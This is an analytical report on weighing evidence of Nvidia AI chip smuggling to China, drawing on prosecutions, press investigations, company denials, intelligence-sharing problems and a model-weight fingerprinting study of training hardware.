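**Operation Gatekeeper.** Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, but the pleas became public only in December. The U.S. Department of Justice says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. It also reports seizures of more than $50 million. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, describes the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses. Both accounts can be true, because a smuggler can sell chips that never arrive. To use the $160 million in an estimate of how many chips are in China, an analyst would need to know how much of it agents stopped.

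Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Fortune (2025), members of the group allegedly found customers in China first, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the first two of four exports took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China, and that law enforcement disrupted the other two. The indictment gives the model and number of chips, which is much more useful than a sum of money because prices vary.

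The March 2026 complaints concern three people named Zheng, Kelly and English. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand. Prosecutors say the real destination was China. According to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities. The Daily Signal also reports that the purchases appeared to have fallen through by February 2024. Nvidia told CRN that the group received no chips from it. The case therefore adds about $170 million to the value of alleged smuggling attempts, though perhaps no chips reached China through it.

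**Earthmade.** Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. He faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

The Earthmade indictment is a good example of how investigators can use ordinary business records. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) traces one order through them. A purchase order lists 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon after, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

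Each record covers a different part of the journey. The packing list is evidence only of the first leg, which was lawful without a licence at the time if Malaysia was the true destination. The evidence for the second leg is the email, whose author was apparently in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent a crime. But the email only describes the shipment, and a Chinese delivery receipt or a serial number from a data centre in China would be stronger evidence.

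The 27 servers account for only about 2.5% of the $300 million. Bank records cover more of the alleged scheme. They show that Earthmade received over $176 million between January and October 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, which don't look like the final users of the servers. The records alone don't establish what each payment was for or where the goods ended up.

In Singapore's best-known case, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would receive their servers. Two of the men were from the cloud company Aperia. Prosecutors put the transactions at about $390 million. Singapore's law minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that the government did not know for certain whether that was their final destination. A guilty verdict would establish that the men lied to the suppliers, but not that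 anyone breached American export controls, and an official should not add the $390 million to a total of chips smuggled into China. The verdict could still be strong evidence about the men themselves, because someone who has lied about where servers are going is a risky buyer.

### How late the charges come

The dates in the American cases allow a rough measurement of the delay:

| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges became public | Months from start to charges |
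|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | October 2023 – December 2025 | March 2026 | 29 |
| Hsu (Gatekeeper) | October 2024 – May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 |
| Janford | September 2023 – November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 |
| Thai order | May 2023 – February 2024 | March 2026 | 34 |
| Geng and Yang | October 2022 – July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |
| Earthmade | 2023 – 2024 | October 2026 | 34–45 |

The dates for Geng and Yang, two Chinese nationals in California accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, come from GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips*. The dates for Earthmade are a range because their source, Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), gives only years for the conduct.

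The median delay between the start of a scheme and charges is a little over two and a half years. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, and there is reason to think the real delay is longer. The table overrepresents quick cases because a scheme that began in 2024 and will lead to charges in 2029 can't appear in it yet. It also omits schemes that will never lead to charges.

The time between the end of the alleged conduct and the charges varies much more. Prosecutors charged the Janford group in the month its alleged conspiracy ended, and Geng and Yang a month after theirs ended. About two years passed in the Earthmade and Thai cases. The authorities probably knew of the Thai order for much of that time, because the suppliers had warned them. The absence of charges against a company is therefore weak evidence that nobody in government suspects it.

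News of an investigation can come out before the charges, though the gap may be short. Gerut reported that Taiwanese authorities had detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July 2026, apparently in the case that led to charges on 24 August. That gave outside observers about a month's warning. Hsu, by contrast, had already pleaded guilty when prosecutors announced the investigation.

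An indictment is better evidence of what a particular person did in 2024 than of what smugglers are doing now, because by the time a case becomes public, the smugglers may have changed their routes and moved to newer chips. Lui's alleged shipments included A100s and H100s, while the Taiwanese case concerns B300s.

### Who never appears in court

Many of the defendants in American cases lived or ran companies in Texas, Florida, Alabama or California. That probably reflects where the FBI can make arrests as much as where smugglers work. A group that buys servers from a reseller in Singapore, pays through a bank in Hong Kong and never visits the United States is much harder to bring to trial. Chang has been indicted but has not appeared in an American court.

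Court files also over-represent smugglers who made mistakes. An official who built a profile from these cases might look for small chip buyers with implausible names, such as a property firm, and miss a real data-centre operator that diverts one server in ten. The Super Micro case is a useful exception, because the alleged organisers included a director of the manufacturer.

For the same reason, nobody can work out the base rate of smuggling from prosecutions. Constantin writes that smuggling cases are "piling up", and the dates support that. The increase could mean that there is more smuggling, that more agents are investigating it, or that investigations from 2023 and 2024 have reached court. To choose between these explanations, officials would need to know the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that authorities or journalists notice. They can't calculate that share from court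 files, which cover only detected chips.

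## News investigations and company denials

Journalists can interview people whom American prosecutors can't arrest. A broker in Shenzhen may never appear in a US court, but he may well tell a reporter his prices and show her a delivery note. The press therefore covers part of the trade that court files mostly miss, sometimes long before any charges. But reporters have no subpoena power, so they usually can't check the broker's bank records or find out where the servers went after somebody photographed them.

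### What a story rests on

A single article often combines several kinds of evidence, which support different claims:

| Basis | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with sellers | That a trade exists, with its prices and usual methods | Sellers exaggerate, or offer chips they don't have |
| Photographs | That someone had a box or server of that make | The place, the date and the contents may be unclear |
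| Sales contracts | That two parties agreed on a model, a quantity and a price | The goods may never arrive |
| Procurement documents | That a named institution sought or bought a chip | The chip may have entered China before the controls |
| Customs data | That goods crossed a particular border | The description may be vague or false |
| Unnamed officials | That someone in government suspects a company | Readers can't check the evidence or the motive |

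Sellers boast to attract customers, and most of the sellers in The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) also took orders in advance. Several brokers could therefore be offering the same shipment, and anyone who added up their claimed stock would count it more than once.

Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so a dealer in Shenzhen risks little by admitting to it. Statements that are bad for business are more convincing. For example, a Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang" told the paper that he avoids big orders because they would be too conspicuous, and a salesman has little reason to make that up.

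It is uncertain how many of the advertised chips are fake. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) write that some online listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. The Wall Street Journal thought that sellers might be passing off refurbished older processors, but that Nvidia's best chips would be almost impossible to counterfeit.

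Procurement documents are better evidence because buyers write them for their own purposes, not for reporters. In April 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of them and found ten Chinese buyers, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The tenders dated from the three months after the controls tightened in November 2023, according to *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia*, an account of the Reuters story in the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. Nvidia replied that the products were on the market before the restrictions.

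A company's claim that it bought its chips before the export controls can be true of the A100, which Chinese firms could stockpile before October 2022. It doesn't work for the H100, because the controls took effect before that chip went on sale and Nvidia never officially shipped it to China. An official who reads about "restricted Nvidia chips" in a tender should therefore check which model is listed.

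Tenders are a poor guide to quantity. The ones Reuters found were worth between $10,000 and $259,000 each. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces smuggling through public data, found only 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months of Chinese procurement records. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade. That seems right, since it could count only chips named in the documents, but the size of the undercount can't be determined from these records.

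Customs filings often need someone to interpret them. The Wall Street Journal saw filings that recorded two deliveries to a Shenzhen merchant in March 2024, one of 20 Nvidia processors from Singapore and one of 40 from an exporter based in Taiwan. The filings didn't give the model, but the merchant told the paper that the processors were A100s. The filings are good evidence that he received the processors, but only his word supports the claim that they were subject to export controls.

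Unnamed officials usually know more than dealers, but their motives are harder to see. Someone in the Commerce Department may want a larger enforcement budget, or hope that publicity will stop a company's shipments before the department can prove anything. Officials who favour selling chips to China have a reason to downplay smuggling. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* noted in March 2026 that the White House had done so. An accurate leak can also mislead. If an official tells a reporter that BIS is investigating a reseller, the investigation is probably real, but the official may not mention that two inspections found nothing.

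### Three investigations in the summer of 2024

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising restricted chips online and made direct contact with 25 of them. Its reporters confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and examined transaction records, customs filings and photographs. They also found a student who had carried six chips from Singapore to China in his luggage for $100 each. The trade looked small and steady. Many of the sellers said they could supply dozens of chips a month, and the paper judged that the sellers together could not meet the needs of one large technology company.

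The New York Times published its own investigation a few weeks later. Its reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. The orders were much larger than those in the Journal's story. One vendor described companies buying 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another trader showed reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China that April, The Decoder reported.

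C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement records for the Times article and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. It also searched trade data and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers marked as containing such chips and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. This evidence doesn't depend on any dealer's honesty, so it supports the interviews better than more interviews would have.

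Adding the two papers' counts, for a total of about 170 active sellers, would probably count many sellers twice, because both papers were looking for shops that advertise to strangers, within weeks of each other. The counts are also of people who claimed to sell chips, and neither paper could determine how many chips reached China.

The Information, a technology news site, followed in August with a report on a single large order. An appliance company in eastern China went to a broker in Malaysia for 300 servers with eight H100s each, at a price of $120 million. According to Grunewald and Fist's summary, the broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre there in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The servers were shipped to China some weeks later.

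The site's reporter interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. This mix is better than dealers alone, because smugglers and Nvidia employees have different reasons to distort the truth. According to a passage from the story quoted by Epoch AI, the order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff. Officials could check this, because Nvidia should have a record of the visit, with an address and a date, if it took place.

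The prices in these stories don't quite match. Both of the large deals work out at about $50,000 a chip, but the Journal's sellers were asking $32,400 for an H100 and roughly $300,000 or more for a server with eight high-end chips. Networking equipment, the broker's fee or falling prices might explain the gap, or the broker might have rounded up the value of his deals.

### Contracts in 2025, company filings in 2026

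In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, after the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The reporters relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The chips included B200s, then among Nvidia's best.

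The $1 billion is an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes a description of the contracts as showing shipments "estimated to be more than" that sum. The estimate also uses black-market prices, which Epoch AI thinks can be up to twice what the server maker charges, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure from an American invoice. One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the total. If that company inflated its sales, the true total could be much lower.

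The paper also published pictures of boxed server racks that sellers were advertising on Chinese social media, with the logos of Super Micro and Asus on them. Both companies said they didn't know how the sellers had got their products, and the paper didn't allege that they knew. A logo shows who made a server, but several companies may have owned it since.

*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, a November 2026 CBS News article based mostly on corporate filings and court records, reports that two American customers of Nvidia have Chinese-owned parents. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent is in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of its incorporation, and in 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The other, Aivres, shared the name of its parent,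 Inspur, but dropped it after the US government blacklisted Inspur companies in China.

Filings are strong evidence of who owns a company, and CBS also had C4ADS examine them, but ownership alone doesn't establish smuggling. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion piece by the analyst Jack Burnham, points out that American export law doesn't stop a Chinese-owned firm from buying chips inside the United States. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of any wrongdoing. Any supplier should question a whisky seller that suddenly wants 300 AI servers, though it may only be a small company entering a fashionable business. The largest sum in the story, $5.6 billion of exports by Aivres to Southeast Asia, comes from an earlier New York Times analysis of trade records, so the two articles count as one source for it.

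The Earthmade indictment doesn't name the manufacturer that sold Greg Lui's company 100 H100 servers. CBS also found that the website of 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker, listed a firm of Lui's as an authorised partner, and that the firm claimed on its own site to be a reseller of 2CRSi products. 2CRSi has told its shareholders that prosecutors in Los Angeles subpoenaed it about a customer it had itself reported. These facts make 2CRSi a likely candidate, but they don't prove that it made the sale, and prosecutors haven't accused it of anything.

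Secondhand reports can make a rental look like smuggling. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from Aivres to an Indonesian telecoms company whose customer was a Chinese AI start-up. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the servers as arriving on "Chinese shores", but also reports that export lawyers considered the arrangement lawful, which is hard to reconcile with an unlicensed delivery to China. The Journal's headline, reproduced in Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), mentions only "access" to the chips. Most likely the racks stayed in Indonesia and the start-up rented them.

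### How the claims have held up

| Claim and date | What happened later | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers can get restricted chips into China (July and August 2024) | Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in 2025, and other cases followed | Well supported for the trade, untested for the dealers in the articles |
| A trader moved over 2,000 chips for $103 million (August 2024) | No known charges | Untested |
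| A $120 million order went through Malaysia (August 2024) | No known charges | Untested |
| Smugglers fool inspectors with copied serial numbers (December 2024) | Prosecutors described the same trick in March 2026, and one defendant pleaded guilty | Well supported as a method |
| Over $1 billion of chips reached China in about three months (July 2025) | Prosecutors alleged that $510 million of servers went in a few weeks of spring 2025 | Partly supported, total untested |
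| Nvidia's large sales to Singapore point to diversion (2024 and 2025) | Singapore said that Nvidia delivers few goods there | Mostly corrected |

The Information reported the claim about serial numbers, and The Edge Malaysia published a summary. In it, five people involved in smuggling said they had got past recent inspections by Super Micro. A person close to Super Micro said that some customers had copied serial numbers onto other servers. Fifteen months later, prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had moved serial-number stickers onto replicas. The alleged replicas date from August and December 2025, so the case supports the claim that smugglers use this method but doesn't confirm what those five people did in 2024.

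The Financial Times's $1 billion total and the Super Micro indictment may partly cover the same servers. The periods overlap, both involve B200s, and Super Micro's products were prominent in the newspaper's account. Epoch AI says nobody can tell how much of the $1 billion passed through the defendants' scheme. Adding the two sums might therefore count the same servers twice, and the indictment does not confirm the whole $1 billion.

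The mistake about Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts, which recorded sales by where customers were billed and so attributed 18% of them to Singapore. Grunewald and Fist treated that share as a sign that many of the chips were really going to China. Singapore's government answered that goods physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's sales, TrendForce reported. That rules out the idea that nearly a fifth of Nvidia's chips passed through Singapore, but it doesn't clear every company that paid from there, because a buyer in Singapore could still have sent servers from Malaysia to China.

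The press has reported reliably on whether and how smuggling happens, but its accuracy on the size of particular deals is unproven. Some claims may never be tested because American courts can't reach the dealers.

Suspects also read press reports. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, an executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and added, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. If the messages are genuine, they could help prosecutors show what both men knew. An article can also prompt smugglers to change their routes, so officials who know one is coming may want to secure records before it appears.

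### The 2018 story about Super Micro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", an article about spying, not smuggling, that involved the same server maker, Super Micro. It claimed that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Super Micro's circuit boards and used them to get into almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The reporters cited 17 unnamed people, some from the companies and some from government.

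Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in unusual detail. Apple, for example, said it had never found such chips, a specific claim that investigators could have disproved. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and an outside firm that tested boards for Super Micro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021 with more sources. Eight years after the first story, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, and no government has publicly confirmed that they existed.

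The story's seventeen anonymous sources are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each confirmed some part of the story, not necessarily the central claim, and several could have been repeating the same briefing. The absence of a chip also counts heavily against the story, because thousands of companies owned Super Micro servers and had good reason to look inside them. Secret proof may exist, but a regulator without access to it should still treat the claim as unconfirmed.

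The smuggling stories are easier to believe because they depend less on anonymous sources. Reporters saw contracts, tenders and customs filings, and several of the methods they described later appeared in criminal cases.

### Nvidia's denials

In July 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said much the same that year, according to CyberScoop. By July there was already a good deal of evidence. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February over servers that, its law minister said, might contain Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) had relayed a report that Nvidia itself was asking Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. American agents had arrested Hsu in May.

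Nvidia may not have known about Hsu. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that the court kept the case sealed until December, when the prosecutor called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Nvidia had reportedly tipped off the authorities about the Thai order of 2023, but that purchase seems to have fallen through. So the denial could have been true if Nvidia meant only that it had no proof of a completed diversion. But many readers would have taken it to mean that no chips had been diverted, which was wrong.

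After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia changed its emphasis, telling Axios that compliance was a top priority and that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board". The statement Axios printed didn't include Nvidia's earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion.

A general denial is weak evidence about whether smuggling is happening, since a company would probably issue one either way. Specific denials are more useful because officials can test them. Nvidia said that the people behind the Thai order received no chips from it, which officials can check against its sales records. It also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and officials can check that against ownership records.

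Nvidia's practical argument is stronger than its denial. The company says data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products, so anyone who builds one from smuggled parts will lose money. Some evidence supports this. Buyers told The Wall Street Journal that they worried about unofficial repairs. The newest systems are also harder to run without help than older ones, because a single rack links 72 chips that must work together and needs liquid cooling.

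Smuggled chips can still attract buyers without Nvidia's support. Sellers in the Journal's report were asking about 30% more than the usual price for an H100 and more than double for an A100, and customers would be unlikely to pay extra for chips they couldn't keep running. Some sellers offered three years of repairs and replacements without Nvidia's help. Chinese buyers also can't get a fully supported server at home, so they have to choose between smuggled servers, computing power rented abroad and Chinese chips. In March 2024, a leading Chinese institute told the country's premier that training large models on Chinese chips often led to crashes.

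Officials can use the argument to judge which claims need more proof. A report that a university bought two smuggled servers is easy to believe. If an article describes thousands of smuggled chips running as one system for months, officials should look for an account of who maintains the system and where the spare parts come from.

### Rating an article in a few minutes

1. **Find the original.** If the article credits another outlet, read that one instead. Retellings lose caveats and go out of date. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* still gave 2 November as the start of Liaw's trial, months after the judge had moved it to March 2027.
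2. **Decide which claim matters.** Most articles contain several. "Dealers in Shenzhen sell H100s" may be well supported in an article whose claim about a particular reseller is not.
3. **Separate what the reporter saw from what people told the reporter.** Note any contract, tender or customs filing, and whether it covers the claim or only something near it.
4. **Check the chip, the date and the place.** An A100 may have entered China lawfully, and a chip in Malaysia may be there for a Chinese tenant.
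5. **Read the verb beside each number.** Chips that someone offered, ordered or bought may never have arrived. Where there is a quantity, divide the price by it and see whether the result is plausible.
6. **Ask what each source gains or loses by the claim.**
7. **See what the denial disputes.** A company that says it follows the law hasn't contradicted any particular fact.
8. **Grade the claim and name the record that would settle it.** If officials can get that record, the article has done its job even if the grade is low.

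An official might give a B2 grade to the Financial Times's claim that dealers in China were selling B200s. The newspaper is usually reliable, its reporters saw contracts and company documents, and the B200 came out after the controls, so the chips can't be stock imported before them. The claim that $1 billion worth of chips reached China deserves a B3 at best, because it is an estimate based on contracts and two-fifths of it depends on one seller. Nvidia didn't dispute any particular contract in its reply. The most useful records would be the serial numbers of the racks in the photographs, which Super Micro and Asus could use to look up the first buyers.

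## Intelligence assessments, official statements and secrecy

An intelligence agency can sometimes secretly read a Shenzhen broker's messages to a customer. Its evidence may be better than anything a reporter has, but the public usually hears only a sentence or two about it, often from an official who won't explain where it came from. Export regulators have a milder version of the same problem, because the agencies that collect most of the intelligence don't enforce the controls.

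### How intelligence reaches BIS

BIS can't intercept messages or run informants in China. It depends on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images. The Treasury's financial intelligence office also tracks suspicious payments.

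In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, describes the way intelligence agencies share their findings with BIS as ad hoc. Agencies send individual reports by email, in briefing books or over the phone, and some assessments arrive only after a violation. BIS has an Information Triage Unit that checks foreign buyers against all kinds of intelligence, but Chung considers such resources scarce and underused. Intelligence officers may join a team investigating a particular company, but only temporarily. According to Chung, the government's Export Enforcement Coordination Center now does little more than keep agencies from interfering with one another's cases.

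Suppose an NSA analyst who follows a Chinese military institute learns that it buys servers from a reseller in Malaysia. A month later, the reseller's name appears on a licence application. The BIS officer handling the application may learn of the link only if the analyst thought to tell BIS or the officer thought to ask.

One problem is that BIS is short of secure offices and computers for classified material. The intelligence agencies also rank their work by a classified list, and Chung expects them to keep treating export enforcement as a secondary task unless the White House moves it up. A long-standing ban on corporate espionage also makes them wary of collecting information that could help particular American companies.

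As a first step, Chung proposes that the intelligence agencies lend BIS about ten analysts and other specialists. He thinks this would need only agreements between agencies, with no new law or budget, and that ODNI could provide temporary secure rooms. The group could later move into a revived coordination centre. The group's findings would also help BIS make faster use of the Unverified List, which names foreign firms whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. Grunewald and Fist had proposed a similar joint team three months earlier. They put smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million, compared with BIS's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million.

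Ten people would cost little enough to make this a reasonable experiment, but the case for it rests mostly on an insider's judgement. Chung gives no example of a shipment that BIS would have stopped with better intelligence, and outsiders can't tell how many reports failed to reach BIS.

### Companies that fear spying, and a department with two jobs

BIS relies on companies to report suspicious customers, as Nvidia and Super Micro reportedly did with the Thai order of 2023. A company may report less if it thinks spy agencies will read its customer lists and technical secrets. To address this worry, Chung suggests keeping companies' compliance reports away from the people who direct intelligence collection, having inspectors general or other independent reviewers check how officials use the data, and limiting the intelligence role mainly to smuggling abroad.

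A strict wall between company reports and intelligence agencies would block information that analysts need. If a supplier reported an odd customer in Malaysia, for example, nobody would connect the report with an intercepted message about the same customer. But passing such reports on would do what the companies feared. A compromise might be to share the buyer's name and address and withhold the seller's prices and designs, though companies would still have to trust officials to stick to it.

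The other objection is that the Commerce Department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. Chung writes that the promotion side regularly opposes broad restrictions, and that this reportedly contributed to the 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. He hopes better intelligence would ease the conflict by letting BIS target specific companies with proven military ties.

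That hope looks optimistic after what reportedly happened with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Morales (2026) reports in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* that the government had prepared to list the company for supporting China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that is right, officials thought they had enough evidence and still didn't act on it. DeepSeek's absence from the list is therefore very weak evidence that officials have cleared it.

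### Who stands behind an official claim

Headlines often attribute claims to "US intelligence" or "US officials", but the backing for these claims varies widely. The strongest backing is a coordinated assessment, in which several agencies agree on a text, record any disagreements, and use standard terms for probability and confidence. Because analysts with different sources argue over the wording, they have a fair chance of catching a claim that depends on one bad informant. Errors can still get through, as they did in the coordinated 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. No coordinated assessment of the scale of chip smuggling seems to be public.

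A single agency's report may be a careful analysis or one informant's raw account, and a news story about it may not make clear which. Another agency may have evidence that contradicts the report. An official who receives such a report should ask whether other agencies have seen it and whether any disagreed.

Testimony to Congress comes from a named official, members can ask follow-up questions, and a deliberate lie is a crime. But witnesses usually present their department's position, and they can refuse to discuss the evidence in public. A named official who makes a claim outside a hearing risks some embarrassment if it proves false, but doesn't have to answer questions about it. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that in July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had acquired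 servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence with the claim.

An unnamed official risks even less, and readers can't tell whether the official read the full assessment or only heard about it in a meeting. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes, November 2026) cited serving and former officials from Asia, Europe and the United States, who described a campaign by China's Ministry of State Security that includes helping Chinese companies smuggle chips. Friendly governments share intelligence, so officials on three continents could be repeating one government's discovery.

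Public evidence supports some of that story. In April the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a Communist Party journal about technologies that China cannot get "by asking, buying or pleading". This is good evidence that his ministry cares about foreign chips, but the smuggling claim still depends on the officials' word, as do their disputed allegations about a Megaspeed executive's ties to the ministry.

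### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and sold there until the United States restricted it in 2023. Nobody seriously disputes that account, but there is a dispute about the company's next model.

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing that model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Buyers had allegedly ordered the chips for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, then taken the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The chips were attractive to DeepSeek because, as The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* explains, they have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut its running costs.

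According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of phantom data centres and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip. The statement disputes the alleged smuggling method but leaves open whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. PhoneArena also reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei chips, but the article quotes no statement, so the denial needs a better source.

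On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company would probably remove technical traces of them. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. The Straits Times carried the story as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

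Retellings quickly made this remark sound stronger than it was. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a fuller version of the story, calls it "US government confirmation", although the Commerce Department had not commented. The phrase "smuggled Blackwells" comes from Saif Khan, a former White House official whom Reuters asked for a reaction. The unnamed official may well have believed that smugglers supplied the chips, but didn't tell Reuters so. It's unclear whether the remark came from separate intelligence or partly from The Information's story. The detail about Inner Mongolia suggests that the official had at least some other source.

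In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training a model, developers fill it with random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the number of cores. Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H800, have 132 cores, and Blackwells have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training changes the random numbers but leaves traces of them. DeepSeek had published the finished numbers, called weights, so anyone could examine them.

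The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced the traces. In a search that large, the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. For six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, all with Blackwell layouts. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4, released in April, the researchers reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell and ruled out chips from Nvidia's rival AMD.

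This is independent corroboration, because the evidence comes from the model itself and owes nothing to the official or to The Information. It covers only part of what they claimed, however:

| Claim about the new model | Who made it | Support by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained it on Blackwells | The Information and the unnamed official | Strong, from the weights |
| It used several thousand of them | The Information | Some, from rough estimates of 1,000–1,500 chips for one version and 2,000–2,500 for the other |
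| The chips are in Inner Mongolia | The unnamed official | Slight: DeepSeek was hiring data-centre engineers there |
| Smugglers took them from data centres in Southeast Asia | The Information | No public support |
| DeepSeek would remove the traces | The unnamed official | Traces remained in the weights |

Even the first row includes a small inference, because the traces come from the chip that created the model's starting numbers, and DeepSeek could in principle have trained the model on different chips afterwards. But it's hard to see why a company with thousands of older chips would borrow a Blackwell just for that first step.

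More importantly, a Blackwell that DeepSeek rented in Malaysia would leave the same fingerprint in the weights as one that smugglers took to Inner Mongolia. The fingerprint's likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 for smuggling against renting, even though it is enormous for Blackwell against Hopper. An official who thought renting was the more likely explanation before November has no reason to change that view because of the weights.

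The evidence similarly supports only part of Kratsios's claim about Moonshot. The weights of Kimi K3, the model he was discussing, match the GB200 or GB300, so he was probably right about the type of chip. The weights don't show whether the chips were in Thailand. If they were, Moonshot's use of them there wasn't smuggling, whatever the export rules required.

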